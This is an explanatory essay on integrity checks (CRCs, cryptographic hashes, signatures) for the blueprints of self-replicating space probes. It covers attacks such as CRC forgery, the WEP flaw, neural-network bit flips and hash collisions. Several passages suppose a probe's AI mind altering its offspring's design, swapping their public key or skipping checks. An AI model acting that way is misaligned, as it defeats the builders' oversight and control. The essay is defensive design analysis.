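A hash is designed to behave like a random function, so changing one bit of the blueprint should produce an unrelated digest, which can match the old one by chance. A hash that never gave the same digest after a one-bit change would have a pattern, so it wouldn't behave like a random function. *reality +- mathematical guarantees*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, points out that if the hash looks random, there must be pairs of files that differ in one bit and share a digest, though that doesn't make them easy to find.

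The engineer can estimate how many of these blind spots a particular blueprint has. A terabit file has 10¹² possible single flips, and a 32-bit hash misses about one in 4.3 billion of them, which leaves about 233 blind spots. These are fixed, so if a cosmic ray flips one of those bits, the altered copy will pass every time, in every probe. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that the blueprint has even one blind spot is about 9 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The engineer can't prove that there are none without trying all 10¹² flips, but has no practical reason to worry.

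Some non-cryptographic hashes do catch single-bit flips. Koopman simulated one of them, a 32-bit hash called Murmur3, on the same blog page as *32-bit CRCs might be insufficient for WiFi* (2024). Murmur3 caught all single-bit flips at the lengths tested and missed about one in 4.3 billion other errors, so it would match CRC-32 in the probe example. Koopman still advises against using a hash for accidental errors, because a CRC or a good checksum of the same width can also be guaranteed to catch two or three flips in shorter files.

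### Copying again after a failure

A parent that rejects a copy will usually make another, which gives a bad copy another chance to pass. The chance that the parent accepts a bad copy on the first attempt is *pq*. With probability *p*(1 − *q*) it catches a bad copy and starts again in the same position. Adding up all the attempts, the fraction of accepted copies that are bad is

*pq* / (1 − *p*(1 − *q*)) ≈ *pq* / (1 − *p*)

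The approximation holds when *q* is much smaller than 1 − *p*. In the worked case *p* is 0.001, so retries raise the number of escapes by only 0.1%. They matter a great deal when most copies are bad. The next table assumes a 32-bit hash and a parent that keeps trying until a copy passes:

| Average wrong bits per copy | Average attempts | Bad copies among 10¹¹ accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.023 |
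| 1 | 2.7 | 40 |
| 10 | 22,000 | about 500,000 |
| 20 | 440 million | 10 billion |

In the last row, one accepted copy in ten is bad, even though the check works as designed. A terabit blueprint copied without error correction would have 1,000 wrong bits per copy, so a perfect copy would essentially never occur. A parent probe that kept retrying would go through about 4.3 billion bad copies before one happened to pass the check, and it would then build from that copy.

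The parent therefore needs a limit on attempts. If it stops after five failures in a row, a parent with working equipment will stop by mistake about once in 10¹⁵ replications, so there is a one in 10,000 chance that this happens to even one probe in the galaxy. A parent that reaches the limit almost certainly has a fault. Koopman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to aircraft. They recommend setting a budget of detected errors per hour and no longer trusting a data source that greatly exceeds it, because a system that produces many errors the check catches has probably also produced a few it missed.

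Recopying only the failed blocks also avoids the problem, because nearly every block copies correctly by the second attempt, even when the whole file almost never does. Neither method helps if the error is in the parent's stored blueprint, since each new copy will contain it. The parent then needs a good copy from somewhere else.

### Errors with a common cause

All of these calculations treat errors as independent, but real errors often aren't. Sheinwald and colleagues write that errors on communication lines and recording media mostly come in bursts, and that a quoted bit error rate is often the burst rate multiplied by the average burst length.

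Bursts can reduce the number of corrupted copies that escape detection. If the error rate is still 10⁻¹⁵ but every burst flips ten neighbouring bits, there are a tenth as many events, so only ten million copies are corrupted. CRC-32 catches every copy that has a single burst. About 500 copies have two bursts, and the expected number of escapes falls to about 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the figure for scattered flips.

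A fault that happens to match the check's weakness is much more likely to go undetected. For example, a blueprint might be stored across several memory chips of 2³² bits each, and an electrical fault might flip the bit at the same address in two neighbouring chips. The flips would be 4,294,967,296 places apart, one more than the spacing at which CRC-32 misses a pair of flips, so the check would catch them. If the layout put them one place closer together, CRC-32 would miss every such fault, and *q* for that fault would be 1. Koopman and colleagues warn that nobody can work out the probability of such a match in advance if the fault is in complex electronics.

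Measurements can show what kinds of errors occur. *32-bit CRCs might be insufficient for WiFi* describes an experiment in which Mohit Balany and Craig Partridge disrupted a WiFi network and captured 1,900 transmission errors. Their data suggest that a considerable fraction of such errors could get past CRC-32. Koopman replies that they don't seem to have considered other 32-bit CRCs that handle sparse bursts better, and that radio is far more prone to errors than cable. A probe's builders could run a similar experiment on their own copying equipment, preferably after ageing and irradiating it.

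A shared cause can also change what the expected number means. Suppose a design fault in the copying equipment flips the same bit in 100 million copies of a blueprint. A 32-bit hash will detect all of them unless flipping that bit happens to leave the hash unchanged, in which case all 100 million will pass. The chance of that is about one in 4.3 billion, so the expected number that pass is still 0.023. A CRC always detects a single flipped bit, so it would catch every copy.

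### Escapes that work and escapes that do harm

An escape is a corrupted blueprint that passes the check. If the parent builds from it, the machine may not run, and only that one offspring is lost. The escape becomes a *viable mutant* if the offspring works well enough to reproduce, but some viable mutants are harmless. The expected number of runaway lines is the number of escapes multiplied by *h*, the unknown fraction of escapes that would start a runaway line.

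The value of *h* hardly matters if the check is good enough. Wiley's comparison with cancer gave about 0.00001 runaways for the whole galaxy. In the worked case, CRC-32 lets through 0.000012 corrupted blueprints, so even if every one of them started a runaway, the total would roughly match Wiley's figure.

A terabit blueprint with one wrong bit is far more likely to produce a working probe than a heavily damaged one. A CRC is therefore certain to catch the errors most likely to produce viable mutants, and the rare corrupted blueprints it misses are more heavily damaged.

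Whether an escape affects the probe also depends on the blueprint's design. Ellery and Eiben put the active part of the human genome at 3%. If a probe's blueprint had the same proportion of unused data, about 94% of two-flip escapes would change nothing that the probe uses. If the builders instead used an all-or-nothing transform, almost no escape would produce a working probe. An engineer who wants exact copies should still count harmless mutants as failures, because an approved redesign may start using data that was previously unused.

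### When extra bits stop helping

A wider check is useless if the equipment that performs it has failed. Let *f* be the chance that a fault makes the parent accept whatever it is given. For small values, the formula becomes

expected escapes ≈ *N* × *p* × (*q* + *f*)

Once *q* is well below *f*, adding more bits makes almost no difference. Koopman and colleagues assume in their autopilot example that the checking mechanism fails about once in ten million hours. If a probe's equipment is that reliable, and the probe tests it no more than three hours before using it, *f* is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷. Up to 30 of the 100 million bad copies would then pass because of faulty equipment, so bits beyond about 22 add little. If the probe hasn't tested the equipment for a century, *f* could be as high as 8%, and up to eight million bad copies would pass however many bits the check uses.

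Testing the equipment just before each replication, or duplicating it, therefore does far more good than widening the check from 32 bits to 256. If two independent checkers must both approve a copy, *f* falls to 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ and a check of up to 44 bits is worth having. With three checkers, the limit is about 65 bits. Going further is hard to justify, because the same tools build all the checkers from the same blueprint, and a design flaw would affect every one.

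For accidental errors, the rest of the probe would not benefit from a check much wider than 64 bits. None of these figures apply to someone who deliberately searches for an altered blueprint that matches the check value.

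## When a cryptographic hash is needed and how long it must be

An *r*-bit check misses heavy random damage about once in 2^*r* times. That rate doesn't apply to deliberate modification, because an editor can test altered blueprints in private and use only one that passes. With a CRC, a short calculation gives the editor a passing version on the first attempt. A good cryptographic hash prevents that calculation, so the editor has to use trial and error, and the hash's length determines how many attempts that takes.

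### Forging a cyclic redundancy check

In the earlier worked division, the message 1101 had the check value 001. Flipping one bit of the message always changes the check value by the same amount, whatever the other bits are:

| Message bit flipped | Change in the check value |
|---|---|
| First | 101 |
| Second | 111 |
| Third | 110 |
| Fourth | 011 |

If an editor flips the last bit, the message becomes 1100 and the check value changes by 011, from 001 to 010. An editor who can't rewrite the stored check value must flip other bits to cancel this change. Flipping the first and third bits works, because they change the check value by 101 and 110, which combine to give 011. With all three bits flipped, the message is 0110 and its check value is again 001.

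The trick works because CRCs are linear, which means that combining two messages combines their check values in the same way. Schäfer derives this in *Wireless LAN Security* from the fact that the sum of two multiples of the divisor is another multiple.

In a real blueprint, the editor makes the change they want and then sets a few unused bits to restore the check value. For CRC-32, any 32 neighbouring unused bits are enough. CRC-32 catches every burst of up to 32 bits, so each of the 2³² settings of those bits gives a different check value. There are only 2³² check values, so exactly one setting gives the value the editor needs, and the editor can find it by solving 32 linear equations. An editor with four neighbouring unused bytes can therefore raise a probe's offspring limit from 2 to 130 without detection.

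If each block has a 32-bit check and the whole file has a 64-bit check, an editor who changes one block needs only 12 spare bytes in it to make both checks pass. A 1,000-bit CRC would miss heavy random damage only about once in 10³⁰¹ times, but an editor could still get past it with 125 spare bytes. The builders could remove all the unused space, but a terabit design will still contain many numbers whose last digits don't matter, and an editor could change those digits instead.

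### A wireless network that relied on CRC-32

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the first security system for WiFi, relied on a CRC to stop tampering. It added a CRC-32 to each message and then encrypted both with a stream of random-looking bits, much as counter mode does. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) described several serious flaws in WEP and practical attacks that exploited them.

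One attack changes a message without decrypting it. Suppose the sender takes the message 1101 and its check value 001 and encrypts them with the stream 0110101:

1101001 ⊕ 0110101 = 1011100

The attacker knows neither the message nor the stream, but wants to flip the last bit of the message. By linearity, that flip always changes the check value by 011, so the attacker flips the matching bits of the encrypted version:

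1011100 ⊕ 0001011 = 1010111

The receiver decrypts this to 1100010, which is the message 1100 with its correct check value, 010.

*Message Modification*, a slide explaining the attack, gives the example of an attacker who changes the dollar amount in a funds transfer without knowing the whole message. A companion slide, *Message Authentication in WEP*, notes that the network already had another CRC for accidental errors and calls CRCs "useless against malicious errors".

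A probe that receives encrypted updates protected only by a CRC would have the same weakness. A rival who knew where the offspring limit was in the file could intercept an update and change the limit without being able to read the update.

### Thirteen chosen flips and a hundred random ones

Experiments on neural networks show that chosen changes can do much more harm than random ones. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) describes a method for finding the most damaging bits to flip in a network's stored weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The method identifies the bits in each layer likely to do the most harm, tries flipping them and records how much worse the network performs. It then keeps the most harmful flip across all layers and repeats the search on the damaged network.

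One test used ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 93 million bits of weights. Flipping 13 chosen bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among its 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The chance that 13 random flips would hit the same 13 bits is about one in 6 × 10⁹³.

The size of the difference depends on how the network stores its numbers. ResNet-18 used eight bits per weight in that test. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) presents a way to search for harmful flips in networks with full-precision weights, which usually take 32 bits each. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and about one random flip in 32 will hit such a bit. Accidents are therefore more dangerous in that format. If a probe's mind is a neural network,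 its builders can reduce the harm from random corruption by choosing a format in which no single flip can change a weight so much, but that won't stop an editor who searches for the most harmful flips.

A CRC would normally detect 13 flipped bits, but an attacker could restore the check value by flipping a few dozen more of the millions of bits that hardly affect the network.

### Three ways to attack a hash

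Every hash function gives some different files the same digest, because there are far more possible files than digests. On average, 2^(10¹² − 256) different terabit files share each 256-bit digest. Cryptographers distinguish three ways of searching for files with matching digests. The last column gives the approximate number of attempts needed for an *n*-bit digest if the attacker can only guess and check.

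| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker must find | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage | A digest | Any data with that digest | 2ⁿ |
| Second preimage | Some data | Different data with the same digest | 2ⁿ |
| Collision | Nothing | Any two different pieces of data with the same digest | 2^(*n*/2) |

A hash is *preimage resistant*, *second-preimage resistant* or *collision resistant* if nobody can carry out the corresponding attack in practice.

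Collisions are easier to find than second preimages because the attacker can compare every file with every other file. Among *k* files there are about *k*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ for an *n*-bit digest, so a match becomes likely once *k* is around 2^(*n*/2). For the same reason, a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday. With a 16-bit digest, finding a collision takes about 320 attempts, compared with about 65,000 for a second preimage.

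A digest therefore has to be twice as long to resist collisions as to resist preimages. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) estimate that it takes about 2⁸⁰ guesses to find either a collision in a 160-bit digest or a preimage of an 80-bit digest.

### Who needs a second preimage and who needs only a collision

Someone who wants to replace an approved blueprint needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest. They write the altered version, then keep changing its unused bits until its digest matches the approved one. A probe's own mind would have to do this if it decided to redesign its offspring after launch, and so would a rival who captured a probe. Preimage resistance matters less here, because the probe already carries the blueprint, and a random file with the right digest would almost certainly be noise.

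A designer who prepares two versions before approval needs only a collision. With a 256-bit digest, they would proceed like this:

1. Write an honest blueprint and a harmful one.
2. Find 128 places in each where either of two choices makes no practical difference, such as the last digit of an unimportant measurement. This gives 2¹²⁸ versions of each blueprint.
3. Compute digests until an honest version matches a harmful one.
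4. Submit the honest version, and let the reviewers approve it and compute its digest as the reference value.
5. Swap in the harmful version, which passes the check.

Reviewers can't catch this attack by reading carefully, because the version they read is harmless. The attack would have got past the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code.

The reviewers can make the attack much harder by adding a random number to the file before computing the digest. The designer can't know the number in advance, so two files prepared to have the same digest will no longer match. With SHA-256, a widely used hash, the number should go at the beginning. SHA-256 reads a file from front to back and keeps only 256 bits of running state, so if two files of equal length reach the same state, their digests will still match after identical data is added to the end of both.

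Second-preimage resistance is enough if every blueprint the hash covers comes from a trusted designer, but few projects can be sure of that. An untrusted designer could be one of the original builders, an engineer in a distant settlement, or a probe's mind asking permission to use a redesign. It is safer to choose a hash long enough to resist collisions.

### How SHA-1 failed

These estimates assume that the attacker can only guess. Researchers found a better method than guessing for attacking SHA-1, a hash with a 160-bit digest that the US government adopted in 1995.

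Finding a SHA-1 collision by guessing takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005, researchers published a method that would take fewer. By 2006, NIST was planning a public competition to design a new hash, and wanted to finish it before anyone showed that the existing ones were insecure. In February 2017, a team from the Dutch research institute CWI and Google produced the first practical collision, two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. Their attack took about 2⁶³ computations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than guessing.

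Two months later, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2017), the international standards committee for information security, issued a statement on SHA-1. According to The Hacker News' *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022), NIST didn't announce the hash's formal retirement until December 2022, almost six years after the collision.

The 2017 attack on SHA-1 produced collisions, not second preimages. A dishonest designer could have exploited it, but it would not have helped anyone replace a blueprint after an honest team had approved it and recorded its digest.

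SHA-1 lasted 22 years before the first practical collision, which is about a ninth of one probe generation in Tipler's faster scenario. Engineers on Earth can replace a weak hash, as they did with SHA-1, but builders may be unable to reach probes thousands of light-years away.

### SHA-2 and SHA-3 in late 2026

The main replacements are SHA-2, a family that includes SHA-256 and SHA-512, and SHA-3, which NIST selected through a competition. As of December 2026, no practical attack on the full version of either was known.

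Researchers test a hash by attacking versions with fewer steps. The full SHA-256 has 64. Wain (2026), in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, finds preimages for the 19-step version in under 90 seconds on one processor core, after 18 seconds of preparation. The attack on the 20-step version takes about 190 hours on a ten-core computer. Other attacks reach up to 47 steps but are only theoretical. The 47-step attack needs about 2^255.6 computations, only a quarter fewer than guessing.

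AI systems have started to speed up this research. Liu and colleagues used teams of AI agents to attack weakened versions of Keccak, the design behind SHA-3. The agents found a collision in a six-round version with a 160-bit digest, solving a public challenge open since 2011. Their attack took about 2⁴⁹ computations instead of 2⁸⁰. Running the AI models for this and twelve other results cost less than $1,000, not counting the computers that carried out the attacks. SHA-3 itself uses 24 rounds and has twice as much internal state as the version in the challenge.

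Similar research on ciphers has not broken the full designs either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a version of AES weakened to seven of its ten rounds. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) suggests that the failure to find anything stronger may be more significant than the attack. Symmetric cryptography includes both AES and hashes.

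In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, understands that the findings affect at least one widely used public-key system. Public-key systems rely on different mathematics from hashes.

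The statement also gives some indirect reassurance about hashes, because it says the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. One of these standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, depends entirely on SHA-2 or SHA-3 for its security, so a practical second-preimage attack on either would probably have affected it. The statement is less reassuring about collisions, because SLH-DSA's designers avoided relying on collision resistance.

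Mistakes in how designers use a hash may be a bigger danger than flaws in the hash itself. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, reports that AI agents found failures in eight published cryptographic designs, including a signature scheme whose hash gave two printable messages the same digest. All the failures were in how the designs used their underlying mathematics, and joining pieces of data without marking the boundaries was a recurring mistake. Suppose a probe joins its offspring limit, 2, to an engine setting, 50, and hashes the result, 250. An editor could change the limit to 25 and the setting to 0 without changing the digest.

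Engineers still trust the established designs. Mattsson (2025, *Updates to the CNSA 2.0 FAQ*) sees no need to replace SHA-2 in existing systems but recommends SHA-3 for new ones. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, is preparing for quantum and AI-assisted attacks, and its researchers chose a hash that the network already uses, according to Danga (2026, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*).

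### An attacker with the power of a star

A civilization that launches self-replicating probes may have enemies with far more computing power than anyone on Earth has. Suppose an attacker uses the entire output of a star like the Sun, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, to compute hashes.

Ordinary computers constantly erase bits as they work, and physics sets a minimum energy for each erasure, the *Landauer limit*:

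*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the computer's temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, *E* is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the star can power about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. If each hash needs 10⁵ erasures, the attacker can compute about 1.3 × 10⁴² hashes a second.

For a 256-bit digest, finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ hashes, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, which this attacker can compute in about a quarter of a millisecond. Finding a second preimage takes about 2²⁵⁶ hashes, or 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, which would take the attacker about 3 × 10²⁷ years. Even if the attacker had 10¹¹ such stars, about as many as the galaxy contains, and used them for 10 billion years, the chance of success would be about one in three million.

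The calculation simplifies a great deal, mostly in the attacker's favour:

- The most efficient SHA-256 machines today, which people use to mine bitcoin, need at least 10,000 times as much energy per hash.
- To stay at 300 K, a shell of computers around the star would have to be so large that light would take about half an hour to cross it. The attacker would have enough energy for a collision in a quarter of a millisecond, but couldn't bring the results together that quickly.
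- Each attempt is assumed to need only a short calculation. That is realistic if the editor puts the adjustable bits at the end of the file, because the hash of everything before them stays the same.

Two other assumptions, about temperature and bit erasure, favour the defender. Colder computers could do more with the same energy, although running at 3 K would make the search only 100 times as fast. A *reversible* computer, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit.

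A less powerful attacker, such as a probe with a gigawatt of power and perfectly efficient computers, would need about 3 million years to find a collision in a 256-bit digest.

### Quantum search and what 512 bits buys

A quantum computer could shorten the search for a second preimage with Grover's algorithm, which needs only about 2^(*n*/2) steps instead of 2ⁿ. For a 256-bit digest, that is 2¹²⁸ steps, the same number as an ordinary collision search. It would be a mistake to conclude that the star's owner could finish in under a millisecond, though, because each quantum computer has to perform its steps one after another. Dividing the search among *M* computers makes it only √*M* times as fast:

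steps per computer ≈ (π/4) × 2^(*n*/2) / √*M*

If each quantum hash took a nanosecond and used as much energy as an ordinary one, the star could run about 1.3 × 10³³ quantum computers at once, and finding a second preimage would take them about 230,000 years. Quantum computers would need error correction, which could make each step take far more time and energy. *Impact of Quantum Computing on Symmetric Cryptography*, a 2025 report from the European standards body ETSI, treats error correction, parallel operation and the time per step as separate factors in the resources required. If each hash took a microsecond and used a million times as much energy as an ordinary one, the search would take about 7 billion years.

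The next table shows how long the star's owner would need for digests of different lengths. The last row uses the faster quantum computers.

| Attack | 256 bits | 384 bits | 512 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.26 milliseconds | 150 million years | 3 × 10²⁷ years |
| Second preimage | 3 × 10²⁷ years | 9 × 10⁶⁵ years | 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ years |
| Second preimage with quantum search | 230,000 years | 4 × 10²⁴ years | 8 × 10⁴³ years |

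Quantum computers can also speed up collision searches in theory, but for a 512-bit digest the standard method would need a table with more entries than the Earth has atoms.

A 384-bit digest, though apparently long enough in the table, leaves less room for better attacks than a 512-bit one. The 2017 attack on SHA-1 reduced the exponent from 80 to 63, or by about a fifth. The same proportional improvement against a 384-bit hash would let the star's owner find a collision in about 40 minutes, while a 512-bit hash would still take over 100 billion years. A 512-bit digest is only 32 bytes longer than a 256-bit one, so there is little reason not to use it for a terabit blueprint.

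### Whether hashes matter only against intelligence

Engineers sometimes say that a CRC is enough for accidents and that a hash is needed only against an intelligent opponent. This is mostly right about the special property of a hash, that nobody can practically search for another blueprint with the same hash, because random corruption involves no search.

Evolution isn't much of a threat to a check, even though it is a search in a sense. Natural selection works by keeping small improvements, but mutants can't get gradually better at passing, because a changed blueprint whose check value is wrong by one bit fails just as surely as one whose check value is completely wrong. Once a changed blueprint has escaped detection, selection can favour its descendants, but it doesn't make the first escape any more likely.

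A search also doesn't have to be very intelligent to get past a check. Suppose a probe's automatic design program makes random adjustments to a blueprint until it passes every test, including the check. The program might have no representation of what the check is for, but at ten million attempts a second it would get past any 32-bit check, whether a CRC or a hash, in about seven minutes on average. Builders who use such programs need a long hash even if they don't expect an attacker.

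Hashes can also help detect random corruption because they are usually much longer than CRCs. Koopman's objection that a hash can miss a single flipped bit matters when the hash and the CRC are the same length, but a 512-bit hash has only about a 1 in 10¹⁵⁴ chance of missing any given change.

A wide hash also doesn't need errors to be random and independent, the condition Koopman and colleagues set for relying on Hamming distance. It detects single flips, long bursts, missing blocks and unforeseen damage about equally well, because an ordinary fault is unlikely to match its internal structure in a way that leaves the hash unchanged.

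The extra computing time for a hash is too small to justify a weaker check on the whole file. If a hash takes 20 operations per byte, a processor doing a billion operations a second needs about 42 minutes to hash a terabit, compared with just over three minutes for the fast 64-bit CRC. In Tipler's scenario, a probe takes 100 years to reproduce, so the hash would add less than a millionth to that time.

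### Theorems and track records

A CRC's guarantees are mathematical theorems, so no future discovery can overturn them. CRC-32, for example, catches every error burst of up to 32 bits. Nobody has a comparable proof that SHA-2 or SHA-3 is secure. The evidence for their security is that many capable people, and now AI systems, have tried to break them and failed. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI describes this as normal for cryptography, where "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them."

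This kind of evidence is convincing over decades but much weaker over the 4 million years that Tipler's probes need to fill the galaxy. The search times in the table don't strengthen it, because they all assume that no better attack exists. A longer digest leaves more margin for partial improvements in attacks, but it won't protect a hash if someone finds a fundamental flaw.

The builders can reduce the risk by storing two digests from unrelated designs, such as SHA-512 and SHA3-512. An editor would then have to match both at once. In 2004, Antoine Joux showed that combining two hashes can add much less strength than their total length suggests, so the main benefit is that the blueprint should stay protected if only one design fails. Computing both would take a couple of hours at most.

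Even if every hash on board eventually fails against deliberate attack, the probes can still use them to detect accidental corruption. The known SHA-1 collisions are pairs of files that someone carefully constructed. Random corruption, such as damage from a cosmic ray, would still get past SHA-1 only about once in 10⁴⁸ times.

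## Protecting the reference value and handling approved redesigns

Even a 512-bit digest is useless against an editor who can overwrite it with the digest of an altered blueprint. The same thing can happen by accident if the probes handle the reference value carelessly.

### Recomputing the digest or carrying it forward

A parent has to give its offspring a reference value along with the blueprint. It can compute a new digest from the copy, or it can pass on the value it received from its own parent. Both methods give the same value as long as the blueprint is intact, so tests on healthy probes could easily miss the difference.

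Suppose the original blueprint has the digest 417 (a real digest would be much longer). Radiation flips a bit in the first probe's stored blueprint, which now has the digest 902. The comparison circuit has also failed, so the probe builds an offspring anyway. In the last column of the table, someone instead deliberately edits the blueprint, which changes its digest to 655, and overwrites the reference value to match.

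| | Damage, digest recomputed | Damage, original value carried forward | Deliberate edit of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First probe passes on | Blueprint 902, reference 902 | Blueprint 902, reference 417 | Blueprint 655, reference 655 |
| Second probe's check | Match, so it builds | Mismatch, so it refuses | Match, so it builds |
| Third probe's check | Match, so it builds | No third probe yet | Match, so it builds |

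Carrying the value forward gives each generation a chance to catch errors that an earlier one missed. If the second probe can get a good copy from elsewhere, its line can continue. Recomputing the value makes the damaged blueprint the new standard, so the third probe will reject a perfect copy if a neighbour later offers one. But carrying the value forward doesn't protect against the editor, because the descendants will preserve 655 just as they would have preserved 417.

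In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark describe an MIT network that made the same recomputing mistake as Twitter's switch. One gateway between parts of the network swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, then sent the damaged data on with a valid check value. Programmers repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through this gateway, and some had to repair their files by comparing them with old printed listings. At one swap per million bytes, a terabit blueprint would pick up about 125,000 swaps each time it was copied.

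"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a check for file transfers in which the receiving computer reads the finished file back from its disk, computes a check value, and returns it for comparison with the original file's. A probe may be thousands of light-years from its original file, so it has to use the check value it inherited for the comparison.

### Where to keep the reference value

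The safest place to keep the reference value depends on who might change the blueprint. All four options below can catch random corruption if the probes pass the value on to each new generation, but none stops a builder who alters the design before anyone computes the value.

| Where the value is | Rival using the update radio | Rival or settlement with physical access | The probe's own mind |
|---|---|---|---|
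| Beside the blueprint | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| In memory that can't be rewritten | Stopped | Can replace the memory | Can give its offspring a different value |
| With other probes | Stopped | Stopped if other probes check the result | Stopped if other probes check and disagree |
| Under a key kept at home | Stopped | Must replace the checking equipment | Must replace its offspring's checking equipment |

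A reference value stored beside the blueprint is easy to copy and compare, but anyone who can change the blueprint can usually change the value too.

Storing the reference value in memory that can't be rewritten, such as a row of tiny fuses that the factory burns once, prevents a rival with only a radio link from changing it. It also prevents the probe's mind from changing the value in its own body by software alone. This protection has a weakness specific to replicators, because the parent makes the offspring's memory and the parent's mind can have the factory burn in any value it chooses.

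Other probes are harder to tamper with because they are light-years away. A new probe could request reference values from several neighbours and use the majority value. If the neighbours are five light-years away, the round trip takes ten years, or 5% of a generation in Tipler's faster scenario. But if they all descend from the same altered probe, they will send the same wrong value. An altered probe may also have lost the instruction to request the values, so its neighbours would have to inspect it without waiting for a request and be able to stop it. Ellery and Eiben would rule out this exchange, because their machines can receive messages but not send them, which stops the machines from pooling their computing power.

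The builders could avoid that conflict by broadcasting the correct digest from home. The digest is only 64 bytes long, and radio signals travel 20 times as fast as Tipler's probes, so the broadcast would reach each new star before they did. The probes would still need a way to verify that it was genuine.

The simplest way to use a key is a *keyed check*, which mixes a secret number into the hash so that nobody without the secret can compute the right value. But every probe needs the secret to do its own checking, so anyone who can read it from one probe can make valid check values for altered blueprints.

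A *digital signature* uses two related keys instead. The builders keep a *private key* at home and use it to compute a signature from the blueprint's digest. Each probe carries the matching *public key*, which it can use only to check signatures. This also prevents the recomputing mistake, because a parent with a damaged blueprint can't sign it and can only pass on the signature it inherited.

An editor can still replace the public key. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, tested signatures on software for robots, each of which keeps a folder of the public keys it trusts. Their system rejected every altered package and forged signature in thousands of simulated attacks. But they acknowledge that an attacker who can write to the folder can add a key of their own, and that no cryptography inside the check prevents this. (They use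 a type of signature that a large quantum computer could break, so a probe would need a hash-based one like SLH-DSA.)

A probe's mind could therefore build offspring with a different public key, or with no check at all. To make this harder, the builders could put the check in the factory instead of the mind. A simple controller, with the public key fixed in its circuits, would run the factory only on a signed blueprint. It would read the blueprint only once, so that nobody could swap the file between checking and building. The mind couldn't use that factory to make one without the check, because the design wouldn't have a valid signature.

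Given a few centuries, the probe's mind might be able to build an unauthorized redesign with its repair tools. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most built-in controls on replicators. The locked factory would still be useful because an unauthorized redesign would require a long construction project instead of a change to a file. That should stop a mind that would skip a check just to finish a task sooner.

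### Why a digest can't judge a redesign

A redesign that fixes a jamming valve fails the comparison with the reference value, and so does one that raises the limit on offspring from 2 to 130. Comparing the old and new files directly would show which bits differ, but someone would still have to work out what the changes do.

Every accepted redesign needs a new reference value, so the builders need an official way to replace the old one. A dishonest editor would want to use that same procedure. The problem is especially difficult when a probe redesigns itself, because the mind proposing the change may be the only one nearby that understands it. The builders can forbid all changes, require approval from a distant authority, or let probes approve their own.

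### Forbidding all change

If every change is forbidden, nobody has to judge redesigns or can be tricked into approving a bad one. The original digest stays valid forever, so the builders can fix it in hardware with no way to update it. Ellery and Eiben apply the same principle to their machines' neural networks. They would train the networks before manufacture and then fix the weights, so that the machines can't learn new behaviour while operating. They have built a two-neuron circuit of this kind that steers a small robot around obstacles.

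However, their circuits are analogue, and no two are manufactured exactly alike. Ellery and Eiben admit to a "quandary" because the weights need fine-tuning to suit each machine, but they want to prevent the machine from adjusting them. One possible solution is to let each probe tune its own circuits but pass on the original weights to its offspring. Similarly, a probe could make ordinary repairs, such as patching a leaking pipe, in any way that left the blueprint unchanged.

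Faults in the blueprint would be permanent. If the valve jams in every probe, every generation has to patch it again, and if someone breaks the hash, the builders can't replace it. The probes also couldn't adopt improvements. For example, a design that cut reproduction time from 100 years to 90 would shorten each of Tipler's generations from 200 years to 190, saving 200,000 of the 4 million years needed to fill the galaxy.

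The greatest danger is that the original design won't work in places the builders didn't foresee, such as the system with hardly any copper. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly says that an institution that halts technological progress to keep its goals from drifting may lack technology it needs to survive, depending on when it stops.

### Waiting for a distant authority

A central authority can collect reports from many probes, test a proposed redesign for decades, have several teams look for faults, and keep distant branches compatible. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution with complicated goals would probably prefer to interpret them centrally, as far as the speed of light allows. The center could then devote many resources to getting each decision right, and other parts of the institution would consult it when unsure. If each part interpreted the goals for itself, the parts might diverge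 and end up in conflict.

The drawback is delay. A probe 1,000 light-years away waits 2,000 years for a reply, and one 50,000 light-years away waits 100,000. Such a system could gradually improve the design, but it couldn't help a probe with an urgent local problem.

Regional authorities would reply faster, within 200 years if no probe were more than 100 light-years from one. But covering a disc 50,000 light-years in radius would take at least 250,000 authorities, each with a private key that someone could steal or misuse. News of a theft travels no faster than light, so probes 1,000 light-years from home would go on accepting the thief's signatures for at least 1,000 years.

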